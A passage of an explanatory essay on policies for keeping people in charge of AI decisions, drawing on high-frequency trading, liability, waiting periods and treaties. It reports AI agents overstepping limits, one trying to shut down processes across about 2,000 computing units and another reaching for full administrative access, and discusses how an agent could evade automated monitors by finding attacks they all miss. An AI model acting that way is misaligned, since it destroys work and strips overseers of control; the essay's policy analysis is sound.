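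Chip controls are also available to only one side. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and have restricted sales to China since 2022. China can't threaten the same, though it can restrict exports of the rare earth metals that many industries need. The United States could offer to relax its controls as a reward for compliance, but China might use the extra chips to break the agreement later.

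*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building compliance checks into chips. If the checks worked almost in real time, they would nearly remove the detection lag for work on those chips, and a cheater would have to win a decisive advantage within hours to escape a response. However, other hardware would still be available.

**Sabotage** is the harshest proposal. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects involved, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. This could work even when a lead would be permanent, because it aims to stop the cheater before it wins. But a changed permission on one server is much harder to see than a large data centre, and no government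 would bomb a rival over a violation as minor as letting an AI process invoices without a clerk reading them.

The threat could also start the war it is meant to prevent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to show that it won't abuse that advantage, because a frightened rival might otherwise attack first. Under an advisory treaty, the attacker might also be wrong about whether a breach had occurred. Nuclear-armed states would need very good evidence before acting on such a threat, and the best evidence would come from the inspections they are reluctant to allow.

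### Would the United States and China be enough?

An agreement between two countries is easier to negotiate than one among a hundred, and each side can tell who broke it. Roussel and colleagues model only two players because two countries have so much of the world's computing power and talent, but they expect a moratorium to be harder with more players.

An agreement between the United States and China might be enough to cover leading AI research for a few years. If both required humans to direct the agents that develop new models, few other countries could continue at the same pace. The agreement would have to bind companies as well as governments, or a laboratory could move its research to a country outside it. The two governments could discourage this by denying companies chips and access to their markets, which few AI companies could do without.

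In other fields, an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough. Russia and Ukraine use autonomous targeting because of each other, and neither would stop just because Washington and Beijing had agreed to. A bank in London or Singapore that let AI agents make its lending decisions could undercut American and Chinese banks that paid people to review each decision. The American and Chinese banks would soon ask their governments for an exemption.

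## Is there anything better than a treaty?

Banks would ask for an exemption from a ban on AI agents because the ban wouldn't reduce the profit from using them. A rule is easier to keep when there is little to gain by breaking it. In 2014, a reader asked whether something would work better than a treaty. A useful test for any proposed measure is whether it reduces the reward for replacing human decision-makers or only forbids replacing them.

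### How machines took over trading

Financial markets are a good place to apply the test, because machines replaced people there years ago and economists have measured the gains. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) recount in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Computers now handle nearly all trades, and trading costs have fallen, so investors have little reason to want the old system back.

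The controversial part is the race for speed. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share in London for £10.00, and the price of the same share jumps to £10.05 on another exchange. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while five rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time. If all six firms are equally fast, a rival's order arrives first five times out of six, and that rival makes 5p a share. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*. Firms that post offers cover these losses by giving everyone, including ordinary investors, slightly worse prices.

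Aquilina and colleagues measured the races using nine weeks of messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed orders, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could see the losers as well as the winners. The average share in the index of Britain's 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Extrapolating from London, the researchers estimated that races in the world's stock markets were worth around $5 billion a year in total.

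A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so no firm could keep a person in the loop and win. Firms also spend heavily to beat other machines. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) describes a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13 and was soon obsolete.

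### Failures too fast for people

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital started using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes the firm made some four million trades and lost more than $460 million. Its staff had time to stop trading, but they spent it looking for the fault while the system kept running. They also removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began sending bad orders too.

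During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the main US share-index futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. But no such safeguard covered all the exchanges where individual shares traded, and some shares sold for a cent.

US regulators responded with trading halts that apply on every exchange at once. If a share's price hits the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. If the whole market falls by 7%, all trading stops for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. A halt gives people time to work out what is happening, but it doesn't reduce the reward for speed at other times. It can also cause panic. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped.

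### Taking away the prize for being first

An exchange can also delay orders on purpose, but if it delays everyone equally, the fastest firm is still first. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed to delay orders that accept an existing offer but not messages that cancel one. This would have given the London seller in the example time to cancel. According to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024), larger exchanges opposed the plan, and the New York Stock Exchange's parent group bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the plan. A newer exchange, IEX, uses a delay, but it addresses only some kinds of latency arbitrage.

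*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a more thorough remedy, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. If one firm sees news 10 microseconds before another, its lead matters only when the news arrives in a particular 10-microsecond window before the auction closes, a ten-thousandth of the interval. Even then, several fast firms would usually see the news in time and have to outbid one another for the £10.00 share. That would push its price towards £10.05, and the seller would get the gain.

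In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching would make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting to trade near the current price.

Batch auctions pass the test for one kind of reward. They let firms be as fast as they like but make tiny advantages in speed almost worthless. They wouldn't bring human traders back, though, because a tenth of a second between auctions is too short for a person to read an order, and a computer would still be cheaper and quicker. To remove the computer's speed advantage as well, an exchange would have to hold auctions minutes or hours apart, and investors would have to wait that long to trade.

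The evidence on how well such auctions work is mixed. Taiwan's stock exchange held one every five seconds from 2014, and was the only major market to run them throughout the day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. In March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that after the switch, traders who posted offers lost substantially more to better-informed or faster traders, although a fall in other trading costs partly offset this. Trading volume also rose, which they attributed mainly to latency arbitrage.

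Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and is more favourable to the switch, finding more trading, smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and steadier prices after it. Citadel Securities is a high-speed trading firm. The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, which makes its effects hard to isolate.

Auctions during the day accounted for 10.4% of trading on European exchanges in July 2026, compared with 52.8% for continuous trading, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) reports that their share of all equity trading, on and off exchanges, rose from 5.2% to 7.9% in the year to early 2026. But traders' orders trigger these auctions, whereas the original proposal would hold them at fixed intervals. They also run alongside continuous markets,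 where the race continues. Some traders may have had another reason to use them. Markets Media reported complaints to the European regulator that the auctions were a way round its limits on trading out of public view.

### Why one regulator mattered

Exchanges have a reason to keep the race going because they sell speed. Budish and colleagues estimate that in 2015 US exchanges charged about a hundredth of a cent per share for trading, but earned $675–790 million from fast data feeds and from renting space beside their computers. In their model, an exchange that switched to batch auctions would win customers from the others. But once a rival copied it, competition would push trading fees to zero, and neither could still make money from speed. The exchanges therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which they all do better if none of them switches, but everyone else does worse.

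The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can give orders to every US exchange, so it could impose trading halts that no exchange would want to adopt alone. According to the same model, an order to hold batch auctions would also work, and a gentler push might be enough, such as barring other exchanges for a year or two from copying the first one to switch. In 2014 the SEC's chair said she was wary of rules that set an optimal speed. Budish was still arguing for a push in 2023.

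US regulators therefore used their power to interrupt the race when it got out of hand, but left the reward for winning in place. No regulator has even that much power over AI worldwide. In an article in The TRADE, the exchange operator Cboe warned that restrictions on share trading in the EU would probably drive business out of the region. Cboe has an interest in saying so, but a country that slowed its own AI agents would have the same problem.

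### Making the owner pay for the damage

Aguirre, who wants to cap the computing power behind AI, also proposes financial liability for developers. Under the plan in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, developers of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face *strict liability*, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody was careless. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would get a *safe harbour*, an exemption from strict liability.

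Suppose human reviewers cost a company €100,000 a year, and removing them adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident costing €500 million. The expected damage is €500,000 a year. If victims have to prove carelessness and succeed one time in ten, the company can expect to pay only €50,000 a year, so it saves money by dropping the reviewers. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, so the company can expect to pay the full €500,000 and saves money by keeping the reviewers. Strict liability therefore reduces the incentive to remove people without requiring anyone to inspect the company's software.

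But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one is worth €20 million, the accident bankrupts it, and its expected bill is only €20,000 a year, so it will drop the reviewers under either rule. Liability therefore deters the worst accidents least, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no courts to hear the case. Compulsory insurance helps because the insurer charges for the risk in advance, and many countries already require it for nuclear power stations. But insurers need to estimate the odds, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to base an estimate on.

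Liability also encourages companies to be safe, which doesn't always mean keeping a human in control. A company that had to pay for every accident would have good reason to prefer Anthropic's automated check, which stopped 89% of dangerous commands, to people, who stopped 13.6%. The safe harbour could restore some of the incentive to keep a person, but companies might hire someone to click "approve" just to qualify. Liability also does little to restrain armies, which are hard to sue for what they do in war.

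### Making everyone wait

The leaders of the biggest AI companies have proposed slowing the race itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

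The waiting period can make room for human review with almost no extra delay. Suppose AI does most of the research, so a company can build its next model in only 20 days, and people need another 20 days to check each new model before it starts work on its successor.

| Rule | Time per model with human checks | Time per model without them | Gain from skipping the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | 40 days | 20 days | 2 times |
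| 90-day wait, checks afterwards | 130 days | 110 days | 1.2 times |
| 90-day wait, checks during the wait | 110 days | 110 days | None |

If nobody may use the new model for 90 days, a company gains nothing by skipping a check that fits into that time. Batch auctions work in a similar way, since a trader who must wait for the auction gains little by arriving early. The wait doesn't help with approvals that come later, such as permission for each experiment during the 20 days of research. Companies could also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a "much stronger" model.

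David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and outside tests more easily than a newcomer can. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public only weeks earlier. But the waiting period would set back the leading company the most, because it has the strongest model to hold back. Lawmakers could also exempt smaller developers until their models reached a set level.

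A more serious objection is that a 90-day wait before each new generation of models could use up American companies' lead over Chinese open-weight models unless China adopted a similar rule. Still, the American companies could begin the waits under a single national law, as the exchanges did with trading halts, while the two governments negotiated.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would reduce the reward for rushing to a limit, since the first company to reach it would have to wait until its safeguards were ready. But competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies would probably need a government's permission.

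They would also need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter in one place and one sixteenth in another, its typical probability (the geometric mean) is one eighth, so its perplexity is 8.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That is a serious drawback here, because practice at finishing tasks tends to turn a text predictor into an agent.

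### Letting AI check AI

An automated check takes little time and money, so competing companies have less reason to drop it than a human check. Anthropic gives examples from its own offices of actions such a check can stop. One agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system, which would have destroyed training runs in progress. Another needed to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

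A government could require checks like these for any agent that handles money, personal data or important equipment. Companies would have little reason to resist, because the checks let their agents work for longer without supervision. But that also makes removing people safer and therefore more attractive, so the requirement fails as a way to keep them in charge.

The strongest objection is that the checker may share the agent's faults. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the system, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to be difficult, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. But if an agent made ten such attempts and the checker's misses were independent, there would be a 52% chance of at least one getting through.

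A second checker would cut the miss rate for a single attempt from 7% to about 0.5%, as long as the two made unrelated mistakes. If both came from the same company and learned from similar data, they might miss nearly the same attacks. An agent trying to evade them could look for attacks that both miss. Regulators could require checkers from different developers, keep some tests secret, and have people investigate a sample of decisions, but they would still rely on AI to notice when an agent had the wrong goal.

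### Agents that obey a treaty

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, wants to build compliance into the agents themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that would refuse to break a treaty, and the institute presents them as a way for states to make promises that rivals can believe. Inspectors could focus on the agent's design, and might then need to see less of how an army uses it.

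This is a way to keep a treaty rather than replace one, and it doesn't change the reward for cheating. But it could make cheating harder, because a general who wanted to break the agreement would have to find another agent as capable as the first, and more people might learn of the switch.

But nothing stops a state from keeping such an agent ready. The proposal narrows what a rival must verify, but the rival would still have to confirm which model was running on every important computer. An agent also relies on the information it receives, so if the treaty requires a person's approval, a dishonest commander could give the agent a false approval.

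States could also interpret the same treaty differently. Türkiye and Russia have already read "human control" in ways that would allow very different weapons, and each state could train its agents on its own reading. The paper suggests either using existing international rules for interpreting treaties or setting up a special body to settle disputes. It also argues that a state should be legally responsible for what its agents do, so that it can't blame the software. It does not yet cover agents deployed by private companies, which leaves out most AI research.

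### Reserving a few decisions for people

A government could also reserve only a short list of decisions for people, rather than trying to keep AI advisory in general. The obvious candidates are decisions that are grave, rare and made slowly. They might include starting a war, cutting off a city's electricity, putting a much stronger AI model to work on its successor, and using nuclear weapons, a decision several leaders have already promised to leave to people.

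Such a rule doesn't reduce the reward for breaking it, but for these decisions the reward is already small. If a company takes 90 days to build a model and its board takes two more days to decide whether to use it, skipping the board saves about 2% of the time, and few companies would break the law for that. A country could therefore adopt the list without waiting for its rivals or inspecting them, and add a treaty later if others did the same.

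However, the reward for skipping a decision can grow as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, skipping the same two-day decision saves 9% of the total time, and the company may start asking for an exemption. Legislators could set a minimum time for each decision, as Amodei's waiting period does, so that nobody gains by deciding faster.

A more basic objection is that great harm can come from decisions nobody would put on the list, such as trusting the faulty intelligence about the Chinese cargo ship. In AI research, agents may run thousands of experiments before a board hears about the result. By then they have shaped both the new model and the evidence that it is safe, so the board would need evidence from people or systems that had no part in the work. That evidence would improve the decision, but gathering it might take weeks instead of two days, and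 the delay would make the board's review more tempting to skip.
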